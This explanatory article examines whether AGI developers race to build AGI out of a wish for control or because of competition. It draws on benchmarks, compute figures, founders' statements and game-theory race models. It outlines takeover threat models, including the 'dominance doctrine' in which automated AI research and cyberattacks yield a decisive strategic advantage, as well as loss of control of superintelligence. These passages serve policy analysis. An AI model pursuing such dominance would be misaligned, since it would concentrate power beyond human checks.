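# Control of AGI development by a few developers: deliberate choice or competition

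## Who is building AGI, and what the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work, though developers define it differently and there is no agreed test for whether a system qualifies. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. A handful of companies lead the effort to build such systems, and people who follow them closely disagree about why they do it. One view is that their leaders want to control AGI, or at least to keep it from rivals they distrust. The other is that competition would push almost anyone in their place to act the same way, whatever they wanted.

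The answer affects what governments should do. A company that hurries only because its rivals do might welcome a rule that slows everyone, but a company whose leaders want to be in charge might not.

### The frontier in late 2026

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains AI at or near the most capable level. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the American frontier as largely a contest among three companies: Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it) and Google (whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini). Meta, with its Muse models, and SpaceX's AI division (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI), which makes Grok, are close behind. According to Gul, dozens of Chinese companies produce competitive models. Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi), DeepSeek and Z.ai (maker of GLM) are the best known abroad,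 but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei also maintain model families.

The size of the gap between these developers depends on how it is measured. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index. On October 27, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57, while Google's best model had 50. A day later, Google's next model took first place with 59 points and held it for less than three weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By November 18, Google had an even better model with 61 points, but it ranked only third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

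How developers below the top three compare is less clear. In the October 27 results, the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. Moonshot had not yet released its weights, the trained parameters that let others run and modify a model. The best models with public weights, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on one of the coding tests. On a test of long office tasks, it and the best models from Meta and SpaceX all beat Google's leading model at the time.

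The size of the Chinese lag also depends on the test. The best open model was only 3 points behind the leader on the previous version of the Artificial Analysis index, but 12 points behind on the new one. Most of the new index uses private questions or held-out answers, which developers cannot easily train toward, and this may explain part of the difference. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. A US government center placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro level with an OpenAI model eight months older and concluded that the gap was widening, though The Decoder points out that independent measurements showed it holding roughly steady. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

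The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the gap at 2.7%. This is mostly consistent with the other figures, because two models can have similar test scores even if one came out half a year after the other.

### Why the number is small

The cost of developing a model is largely fixed. The developer pays it before the model earns anything, and it is the same whether ten thousand people use the model or a billion. If a model costs $5 billion to develop, a developer with a billion users has to recover $5 from each of them, while a rival with the same development cost and ten million users has to recover $500 from each.

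OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2025, about half of OpenAI's computing capacity went to research and training and the rest to serving users, which implies roughly $8 billion for research and training. Epoch AI estimated earlier that, in 2024, most of the research and training share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A follower that already knows which experiments worked can probably avoid much of that spending, which would help explain how developers with smaller budgets stay within months of the leaders.

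Money alone does not get a developer started, because it also needs chips, and buildings with enough electricity to run them. OpenAI's computing capacity drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI estimates each developer's capacity as an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip:

| Developer | Capacity in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Where it comes from |
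|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents nearly all of it |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's own fleet |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents nearly all of it |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's own fleet |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX's data centers, which also serve outside customers |

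The ranges overlap so much that the order of the first two is a guess. The last column matters more for the number of developers. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. A newcomer without its own data centers has to rent capacity, often from a company that builds competing models. SpaceX now also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

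Renting on this scale means committing money years ahead. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing disclosed seven computing contracts worth $630 billion in total. Anthropic must pay 70% of that, about $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Few companies could find a supplier willing to sign such a contract.

Staff are harder to count. Few people have run a training job across a hundred thousand chips, and they learned how at companies that owned or rented the chips, so experience is concentrated at companies that already have the computing power. It is unclear how high a barrier this is. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, released its LongCat 2.0 model in June 2026, and by the end of that month it was among the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace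 for AI models. Gul adds that Meituan trained it entirely on Chinese chips. Capable teams can evidently form in unlikely places, though staying at the very top may require more.

A better model attracts customers, their payments attract investment, and the money from both buys the computing power for the next model. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing. In the second quarter of 2026, it took in $11.6 billion against $5.6 billion of computing costs. It also raised $65 billion from investors in May, and Tully puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI found that growth in revenue and funding has let Anthropic and OpenAI expand their computing capacity faster than the world as a whole. A company without this revenue has to persuade investors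 to pay for several generations of models before it has comparable customers.

Other developers can still join the leaders, however. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that until June 2026 only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model above 50 points on the version of the index then in use. Six weeks later, Z.ai, SpaceX, Meta and Moonshot did too. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier, although private AI investment in China was $12.4 billion, against $285.9 billion in the United States. This comparison probably makes them look more frugal than they are, since private investment leaves out much of what a company like ByteDance spends from its own revenue. High costs therefore explain fairly well why few companies lead, but less well why more do not follow closely. Politics is part of the reason more do not, as Ahmed names export controls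 among the pressures on Chinese laboratories.

### Three questions that run together

Arguments about these companies often mix three questions: why there are so few developers, why each of them is hurrying, and who would hold power if one of them built AGI.

An industry can have few companies without anyone intending it and without the companies racing. A town usually has one water company because nobody would pay to lay a second set of pipes, and that company is in no rush. Companies can also race when there are many of them. Gul describes dozens of Chinese developers competing as fiercely with one another as with foreign companies. It is therefore impossible to tell from the economics of training what the leaders of OpenAI or Anthropic want. They would face the same high cost of entry whether or not they wanted to control AGI, though it would be convenient for them if they did.

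Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) says such race dynamics make every other risk from AI worse, because they create pressure to release systems before adequate safety testing. But outsiders can't tell from a fast release schedule whether a developer fears losing customers or wants to reach AGI first.

The question about power concerns outcomes. Power concentration is a situation in which a few people or bodies can decide matters for everyone else without effective checks. Grey and Segerie use the term more loosely, for AI capabilities coming under the control of fewer actors. Under the stricter definition, three companies that courts, customers and regulators can restrain do not hold concentrated power, even though they are few. The extreme case of power concentration is a decisive strategic advantage,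 a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others.

Cotra (2026) observes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Cotra worries that a lead of a few months could matter far more if AI systems took over AI research and sped it up enormously. In that case, a developer that had raced purely out of fear would hold the same advantage as one that had planned to gain it, though the two might use it differently.

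### Control, denial and competitive pressure

The dispute itself is mainly about the hurry, and it turns on three possible causes.

The control motive is the wish to be the one who decides how advanced AI is built and used. The founder of a family bakery might turn down a generous offer from a chain for a similar reason. Selling would make the founder richer, but the founder would lose the final say over what the bakery makes.

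The denial motive is the wish that a particular rival not have advanced AI, regardless of who else has it. A supermarket has a similar motive when it sells a vacant lot next to its store on the condition that one named discount chain never opens there. The supermarket has no plans for the lot and would accept any other business there, including another grocer.

A developer is under competitive pressure when it expects to lose money, staff, customers or influence if it slows down while others do not. Similarly, two shops on the same street might each open on Sundays because the other does. Both owners would rather have the day off and would be relieved if the town made every shop close, but neither will close alone.

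A decision often serves several purposes at once, and the person who makes it may not know which mattered most. By July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a proposal for regulating the most capable models, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported. Outside testing that applied to everyone would ease competitive pressure, since no company would lose ground by submitting to it. It might also shut out particular rivals, depending on who set the standards. Critics fear that complicated rules would entrench the largest companies, which already have the lawyers and security teams to comply, and that would suit anyone who wanted to stay in control. Someone who simply thought the technology was dangerous would write the same proposals.

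Speaking of what a company wants is also a simplification. A founder may care about having the final say, an investor about the return, and a researcher about working where the best models are. Public documents do not distinguish between these people. According to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate AI research. That is a direct statement of competitive pressure, but lawyers and executives prepared the prospectus to sell shares, and an engineer or a safety researcher at the company might give a different reason for the pace of the work.

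## The case that leading developers seek control

The argument that the heads of the leading companies want control has four premises:

1. AGI would give its first holder great power over everyone else.
2. The founders and heads of the leading developers believe this.
3. They distrust particular rivals with that power.
4. They are building AGI themselves for that reason, and would do so even if no customer or investor pushed them to.

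The first premise is a forecast about technology. The argument can survive if the forecast is wrong, because founders who believe it will act on it anyway. Outsiders can check fairly well what the founders believe and whom they distrust, because the founders have written about both. The last premise attributes a motive and makes a claim about a hypothetical world without market pressure, so no single document can settle it.

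### What the founders believe about power

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) calls the belief in the first premise the "dominance doctrine" and sets out its steps. First, as in Cotra's worry, AI systems take over AI research, after which even a small lead keeps growing. The leader then uses these systems to develop weapons and defenses, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. This gives it a decisive strategic advantage, which lets it force every other AI program to stop. The doctrine assumes that the people operating a superintelligence can control it.

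Several founders have written statements that fit the doctrine. Shane Legg, who cofounded DeepMind in 2010, wrote in his doctoral thesis that intelligence well beyond the human level would be "a source of enormous power". The Buddhism and AI Initiative quotes the passage in *Timeline of the AGI Movement* (2026), a history of the ideas behind AGI. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, wrote in July 2024 that either the United States and its allies would lead in AI or authoritarian states would use it to expand their power, and that there was "no third option". Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

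So the second premise is well supported, at least for these three. The passages also show some distrust, although Altman's is of foreign governments, not other companies. None of the three writers says in these passages that he or she should hold the power. Legg adds that enormous power brings enormous responsibility, which could reflect either a hope to rule or worry.

### The critics' accounts of motive

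Critics of the companies are more willing to say what the companies' leaders want. In *The Compendium* (2024), an online document about the risks of AGI, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues say that "ideologically motivated individuals" are driving the race with backing from large technology companies. They attribute the race to the belief that AI will bring extreme power to whoever builds it first.

Connor Leahy, who heads the AI company Conjecture, went through the document's classification of the people in the race in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*. There are five groups, with a lot of overlap between them:

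| Group | What its members want, according to Leahy | Examples he gives |
|---|---|---|
| Utopists | To build AGI first and use it to create an ideal world | Anthropic, many people at OpenAI |
| Big tech | Power, whether or not they believe in the ideal world | The companies that fund the laboratories: Amazon, Google and Microsoft |
| Accelerationists | All new technology, which they consider a moral good | Libertarians in general |
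| Zealots | For AI to replace humanity | Google cofounder Larry Page, the AI scientist Richard Sutton |
| Opportunists | Money and influence from whatever is in fashion | People who used to work on blockchain |

Leahy says that utopists started the race at small companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI, and that big tech now supplies most of the resources. He finds big tech more ruthless but more predictable, and so easier to regulate. He worries more about the utopists, because people who expect a perfect world can justify almost anything that gets them there sooner.

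Only the utopists and big tech fit the argument that developers seek control. An accelerationist doesn't much care who builds the technology, and an opportunist will leave when there is no more money to be made. Zealots hope for a future in which no person is in charge, which is close to the opposite of seeking control. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI division, shows how hard it is to sort real people into these groups. In October 2026, he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system). *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many people took this to mean that AI should replace humans. But Fortune (2023) reported that Musk had earlier proposed taking control of OpenAI so that it could catch up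 with Google, which looks much more like a wish to be in charge.

Leahy's best evidence for motives other than money is the timing. Until recently, he says, the spending on AGI would have made no sense to a Wall Street analyst, yet people pursued it anyway. DeepMind set out to build general-purpose AI twelve years before ChatGPT showed there was a mass market for it. Even after ChatGPT, OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever raised $1 billion in 2024 for Safe Superintelligence, a new company with no commercial goal.

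The timing is much weaker evidence about the motives of big tech, which put in most of its money once there was something to sell. In Keep the Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre notes that most companies are quite honest about two of their reasons for building AGI, which are to make society more productive and to make money. A general system would also be unusually lucrative because its owner could enter every industry at once. A company that wanted only profit would spend just as heavily as one that wanted power, and Leahy offers nothing to distinguish the two.

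Leahy's own explanation is partly about competition. He thinks most bad outcomes come from systems rather than bad people. In his view, anyone in the race has an incentive to keep racing, and anyone who drops out leaves it to people who care less about the danger. These incentives also affect who ends up in charge. If the head of an oil company doubts that climate change is serious, Leahy sees no reason to doubt it too, because someone who took it seriously would probably not have that job. He expects AI companies to select their leaders in the same way.

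Leahy rejects the conclusion that the companies' leaders can do nothing. He says someone who felt trapped in a race would go to the president, the United Nations and every newspaper that would listen, and ask for help stopping everyone at once. Instead, he sees companies asking for voluntary commitments and technical standards they write themselves, which reminds him of tobacco companies calling for more research on lung cancer. He said this before the heads of the three largest developers published their proposals for regulation in the summer of 2026. Those proposals weaken his point, but how much depends on whether they would restrain the developers.

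### An ideology behind the race

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), computer scientist Gebru and philosopher Torres trace the race to build AGI to seven overlapping ideologies whose initials give the bundle its name: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to use technology to give people much longer lives and new abilities. Gebru and Torres say all seven share the hope that technology will produce "posthumans" who spread from Earth across the universe, and they trace this hope to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that it leads to AI systems that harm marginalized groups and centralize power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability. They would prefer that researchers build systems for well-defined tasks, which people can test for safety.

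AGI matters to these movements because a superintelligence could design the ideal world. In the encyclopedia article *TESCREAL*, Torres writes that believers therefore conclude that humanity must build AGI as fast as possible, while making sure that its builders can control it.

That last condition might not be a control motive, though it sounds like one. "Control" can mean that a machine does what its operators intend, or that its operators get to decide things for other people. Nearly everyone who fears AI wants the first kind of control, including people who would never build it, so the claim that a developer wants the second kind needs separate evidence.

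The historical part of the claim is fairly well supported. Legg took part in SL4, an early mailing list about superhuman AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in the 1990s, and the Buddhism and AI Initiative reports that DeepMind found its first funders through Yudkowsky's network. But Yudkowsky is now among the best-known opponents of building superintelligence and coauthored the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some people from this small circle went on to work on building AGI while others want to stop them, so membership in it can't explain which side someone took.

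In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, reports their claim that these ideologies drive the race even though not everyone who works on AGI holds them. This is more plausible than claiming that everyone does, but it is harder to test, because an engineer who has never heard of longtermism is no longer a counterexample.

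The Buddhism and AI Initiative draws on *The Compendium* and the work of Gebru and Torres, and concludes that the ideology did not start out as a disguise for power or profit. This seems right, because a mailing list in the 1990s offered little of either. But a belief held sincerely for twenty years can become very profitable, and it is then hard for outsiders to know whether the belief or the profit motivates the people who hold it.

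Torres's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, from September 2026, raises a different objection, that AI companies talk about respecting democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent. Leahy similarly says that he may have a favorite future for humanity, but he would have no right to impose it on others by building AGI first. This objection is serious whatever the companies' motives are. A company that risks everyone's life without asking has wronged them whether it acted out of ambition or fear, so the lack of consent is not evidence that it wants control.

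### "Better us than them"

The developers make their own version of the argument, presenting themselves as the careful ones. Anthropic is explicit about both its distrust of rivals and its decision to build. It describes its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Its other published reason is that much safety research needs access to the most capable models.

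The bet depends on the claim that someone will build AGI anyway, which several critics dispute. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says that talk of AGI adds "a veneer of inevitability" and gives governments an excuse to do nothing. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes technology leaders as prophets who call superintelligence inevitable and themselves the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, thinks the companies are really scared of competition. The claim is certainly somewhat circular, because each company that enters because others will build AGI gives the next one more reason to believe it.

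Even if someone will build AGI anyway, being more careful than a rival isn't enough to justify joining the race. Suppose a careless developer working alone would have a 30% chance of losing control of its AGI, and a careful one would have a 20% chance. If the careful developer enters and the two race, both have less time for testing, and the risk rises to 40% for the careless developer and 30% for the careful one. Even if the careful developer were certain to win, the world would face the same 30% risk as if that developer had stayed out, and any chance of it losing would make the risk higher.

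The result changes if the careless developer was already racing someone else. The risk then starts at 40%, and a careful newcomer that wins lowers it to 30%. These numbers are invented to illustrate the disagreement. Anthropic could be right about its own care and still be wrong to enter if its entry speeds up other developers enough.

### The same argument between countries

The national version of this argument replaces the careless company with an authoritarian state, usually China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expects superintelligence about a year after AGI and thinks it would give its holder a decisive military advantage. He argues that if China got it first, a stable totalitarian regime might rule the whole world.

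Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed a way to prevent this. A coalition of democracies would secure a lead in powerful AI, partly by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would then offer a share of the benefits to other countries that supported it. Amodei called this strategy an "entente".

Amadori and colleagues describe plans in which the coalition stays ahead and then uses its position to press other countries, by diplomacy, to give up developing the most dangerous AI. Supporters are not confident of winning and take China seriously as a contender, and that uncertainty is part of why they want to hurry. Such plans specify which countries should lead but not which people within them. Amadori and colleagues point out that whoever operates a superintelligence inside a democracy might be able to escape that democracy's checks.

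Leahy thinks racing China would not help even if China were certain to race. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a Chinese one would kill everyone, and an American one built in the same hurry would do so a little sooner. Leahy therefore rejects the comparison, common among the strategy's supporters, of the race to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by competing whatever the other side does.

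The physicist Max Tegmark has made much the same objection to Amodei's proposal, calling the contest a suicide race rather than an arms race. He argues that even people who worry more about permanent dictatorship than extinction would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it, and that the same is true for China. Each side, he says, could keep developing powerful AI tools that it knows how to control, and neither would have a reason to try to conquer the other.

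The strength of this objection depends on how likely loss of control is. If it is nearly certain, Leahy and Tegmark are right that there is nothing to win. Amadori and colleagues list Amodei's estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 10% to 25%, including deliberate misuse. Someone who accepts that estimate and thinks a Chinese victory would probably mean permanent tyranny could reasonably see racing as the smaller risk. Tegmark's alternative also requires each government to trust that the other is building only tools, and it isn't obvious how either would check this.

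Both sides of this dispute agree that a controllable superintelligence would bring enormous power, but they disagree about whether anyone can build one in time. That is an engineering question, and a person can be much too optimistic about it without wanting to rule.

Fear of losing an AI race to China is useful to a company that wants to build quickly, which makes the company's warnings about China weaker evidence of what it actually fears. The companies didn't invent the rivalry, however. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

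### Whether careful people should stay

"Better us than them" is also a reason for an individual to work at one of these companies, but Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, no longer accepts it. In October 2026 he called on the staff who care most about safety to leave the frontier developers. At a summit in Copenhagen earlier that year, he blamed the race on "competition and greed for domination" and said that companies led by people of goodwill must do what the others do or disappear, as CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition* records. He wanted democracies to make rules that apply to all the companies.

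Those who stay can reply that the work will go on without them and that less careful people will do it. Leahy's point about selection gives them some support, since every worried person who leaves makes the average employee less worried. It also counts against them, because the people who remain and get promoted may be those who would never have objected. Leaving would at least hurt the companies somewhat, because few people have experience training models at this scale. Those who stay can also speak out. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a petition asking Washington to create international tools for slowing AI development if it starts to move beyond human control.

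### From distrust to a wish to rule

The weak step in the case for a control motive is inferring a wish for power from distrust. Suppose a guest at a party takes the car keys from a friend who has been drinking and drives everyone home. The guest thought, correctly, that the others would be safer with a different driver, but may not have wanted to drive and might have been delighted to see a taxi. A developer that builds AGI to keep it out of reckless hands could likewise have a denial motive, wanting to keep control from others without wanting it for itself. To show a control motive, critics would need some reason to think that the developer would insist on building AGI even if another developer it trusted could do so instead.

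Leahy sees two groups among people who say they worry about AI. One wants to prevent the risk, and the other thinks AGI is acceptable as long as they control it. He says the two groups take each other for allies and don't realize how deeply they disagree. Members of both would say they don't trust the other developers, so that statement doesn't reveal which group someone belongs to.

The more rivals a developer distrusts, the harder it is to distinguish wanting control of AGI from wanting to keep it out of the wrong hands. Musk distrusted Google and helped found OpenAI, then fell out with OpenAI and founded xAI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety concerns and started a competitor. Each of these decisions makes sense as a response to one rival. But someone who considered every existing developer and government unfit would behave exactly like someone who wanted to be in charge, and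 the rest of the world might not care about the difference.

A developer that distrusts a rival also doesn't have to build a stronger model than the rival's. Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, argued in July 2026 that giving everyone access to "personal superintelligence" would guard against a future in which a handful of companies and governments are in control, Axios reported. This position is convenient for Meta, which trails the leaders, but it is an answer to the fear of a powerful rival that doesn't require any one company to come first. A limit on every developer would be another. A developer that tries to lead instead may simply prefer to, or it may have concluded that these options won't work, for instance because open models would also reach terrorists or because China would ignore a limit.

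DeepMind had almost no competition when it started, so its early years are probably the best evidence that someone would build AGI without market pressure. But for the same reason, its founders can't have been trying to keep AGI from a rival company that was about to build it. Aguirre recalls that many AI researchers started out as idealists, and scientists have often wanted to be the first to make something without wanting to use it to control anyone.

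## The case that competition leaves developers little choice

Unlike DeepMind in its early years, every frontier developer now has several rivals, and this limits what the head of one company can achieve by slowing down. Suppose the head of one developer decides the work is going too fast and halves the company's pace. Within months, competitors have better models. Customers switch, investors follow, and researchers who want to work on the best systems leave. AGI arrives at about the same time as it would have otherwise, and the company most worried about it now has the least influence over how it is built. If this is right, the developers could all prefer a slower pace and still hurry, and replacing their leaders with more cautious people would change little.

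Two of those leaders have said nearly this in public. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when someone asked if he would support pausing on condition that all his competitors did the same. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition in July also blamed "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

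The speakers give up nothing by making these statements. Someone who wanted to control AGI could also promise to pause if everyone else did, as long as the others were unlikely to. An analysis of what each developer gains and loses is better evidence for this view.

### Two games that look alike

In this example, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or hurry. The scores below stand for everything a developer cares about, including profit, influence and safety. A's score comes first.

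| | B slows | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A hurries** | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B slows, A gets 6 by slowing and 8 by hurrying. If B hurries, A gets 1 by slowing and 4 by hurrying. A does better by hurrying in both cases, and so does B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both hurry and get 4, although both would have got 6 by slowing.

Now suppose that customers would avoid a developer that cut corners while its rival was being careful. Hurrying alone is then worth only 5 instead of 8, and the other scores stay the same:

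| | B slows | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **A hurries** | 5, 1 | 4, 4 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Each developer wants to slow down if it expects the other to, but wants to hurry if it expects the other to hurry. Two developers that would both rather slow down can therefore get stuck hurrying because neither trusts the other to slow down.

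Let p be the probability A assigns to B slowing. Slowing gives A an average of 6p + 1(1 − p), which is 1 + 5p. Hurrying gives it 5p + 4(1 − p), which is 4 + p. Slowing is therefore better for A only if it trusts B enough to put p above 75%. Verification can solve the problem if inspectors can visit B's data centers and convince A that B has slowed, because A will then slow too.

In the prisoner's dilemma, hurrying gives A an average of 4 + 4p, where p is the probability that B slows. Slowing would be better only if p were above 3, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. Even if inspectors assure A that B has slowed, A gets 8 by hurrying and 6 by slowing, so it would still hurry, knowing that B is easy to beat.

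Solving the prisoner's dilemma in a single round requires changing the scores. A penalty of slightly more than 2 points for hurrying would turn it into an assurance game, in which each side would slow down if it could verify that the other was doing the same. A penalty of more than 3 points would make slowing the better choice for A whatever B did, so A would need to trust whoever collected the penalty rather than B.

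Amodei's answer fits both games. Someone who would prefer to pause if everyone else did is in an assurance game and needs only to see that the others have paused. But he asked for an enforceable agreement, which suggests he expects at least one rival to be tempted to break it.

### A race between two countries

Whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma depends mostly on how dangerous they think rushing is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, lets readers set their own probability of doom with sliders. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, gives an exact condition for when a race between two countries is a prisoner's dilemma.

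In the model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. It receives a benefit A, while the other receives B from adopting the technology later. Both countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less effort to reduce risk. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which covers dangers such as misuse, war and losing control of the AGI.

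When both stay at baseline, each expects 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. It therefore gains by accelerating when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the increase in a country's chance of being first, multiplied by how much better first place is than second. If this product exceeds the cost, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in an assurance game, which the RAND report calls a coordination game.

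For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 20%. The left side is then 0.3 × 80, or 24, and each country can expect the following:

| What the country and its rival do | If c is 10 | If c is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 60 | 60 |
| The country accelerates alone | 74 | 54 |
| The country stays at baseline alone | 26 | 6 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

With a cost of 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, but at 30, a country that trusts its rival will stay at baseline.

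The difference between A and B also depends on what the people in charge want. Suppose the head of a company mainly wants the world to have safe AGI and would be almost as happy if a rival built it. For this person, B might be 80 instead of 20, which lowers the left side to 6. That is less than the smaller cost of 10, so the game is an assurance game even at that cost. Someone who badly wants to be the one in charge sees a much larger difference (a quantity some other race models call enmity) and so may face a prisoner's dilemma in the same industry. Wanting control makes competitive pressure stronger, so the two explanations are not fully separate. But the pressure can exist without a wish for control, since coming second can also cost a company a great deal of money.

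One assumption in the model may make racing look better than it is. Both countries suffer the full harm as soon as either accelerates, so a country whose rival is already racing adds no danger by joining in. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. In the example where the harm is 10, joining a rival's race raises a country's expected result from 26 to 50. If joining also caused 30 points of additional harm, the country would end up with 20, less than the 26 it would get by staying out.

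### When the choice repeats

Countries and companies can change their pace during a race, so Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p. If it fails to arrive, the countries collect a return on their ordinary AI progress before the next round. Each country receives C if both are at baseline, D if both are accelerating, and F if it accelerates alone.

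If each country has to pick one pace and keep it until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

In the example with a cost of 10, the second bracket is 14. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a company has to earn about 1.6 points more per round from restraint than from accelerating alone. This would rarely happen, because the company with the best model usually earns more before AGI arrives.

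Restraint is much easier to sustain if the countries can react to each other. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger" strategy, in which both stay at baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. Restraint then holds when

c + (p / (1 − p)) × (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is what a country loses by ending the agreement, and the right side is what it gains from one round of cheating. In this example, the cost is still 10, and the returns are 5 for mutual restraint, 3 for mutual acceleration and 8 for accelerating alone. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the left side is 28 and the right side is 6.9, so neither country cheats, even though a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance is 80%, the left side is 10.5 and the right side is 20.2, and the agreement collapses.

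An agreement that works while AGI is distant could thus fail as AGI gets close, when it would matter most. The RAND model keeps the probability of arrival fixed, but both sides would probably see it rising. They might then expect the agreement to end soon, which would give them less reason to respect it now. The threat of retaliation also works only if a country can detect cheating, so verification is useful even in a prisoner's dilemma if the game continues for long enough.

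The model assumes that governments direct their companies. A company deciding alone would probably lose less from a catastrophe, because it can't lose more than it is worth and most of the harm would fall on other people. The same technology could therefore put two governments in an assurance game and two companies in a prisoner's dilemma. Making companies pay for more of the harm would narrow this difference. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that well-designed private liability could deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential.

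### Racing when winning is bad

Two-player models leave out the effect of having more companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more firms increases the share spent on speed and makes AGI more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. The more rivals a firm has, the more likely one of them is to reach AGI first if it delays for safety.

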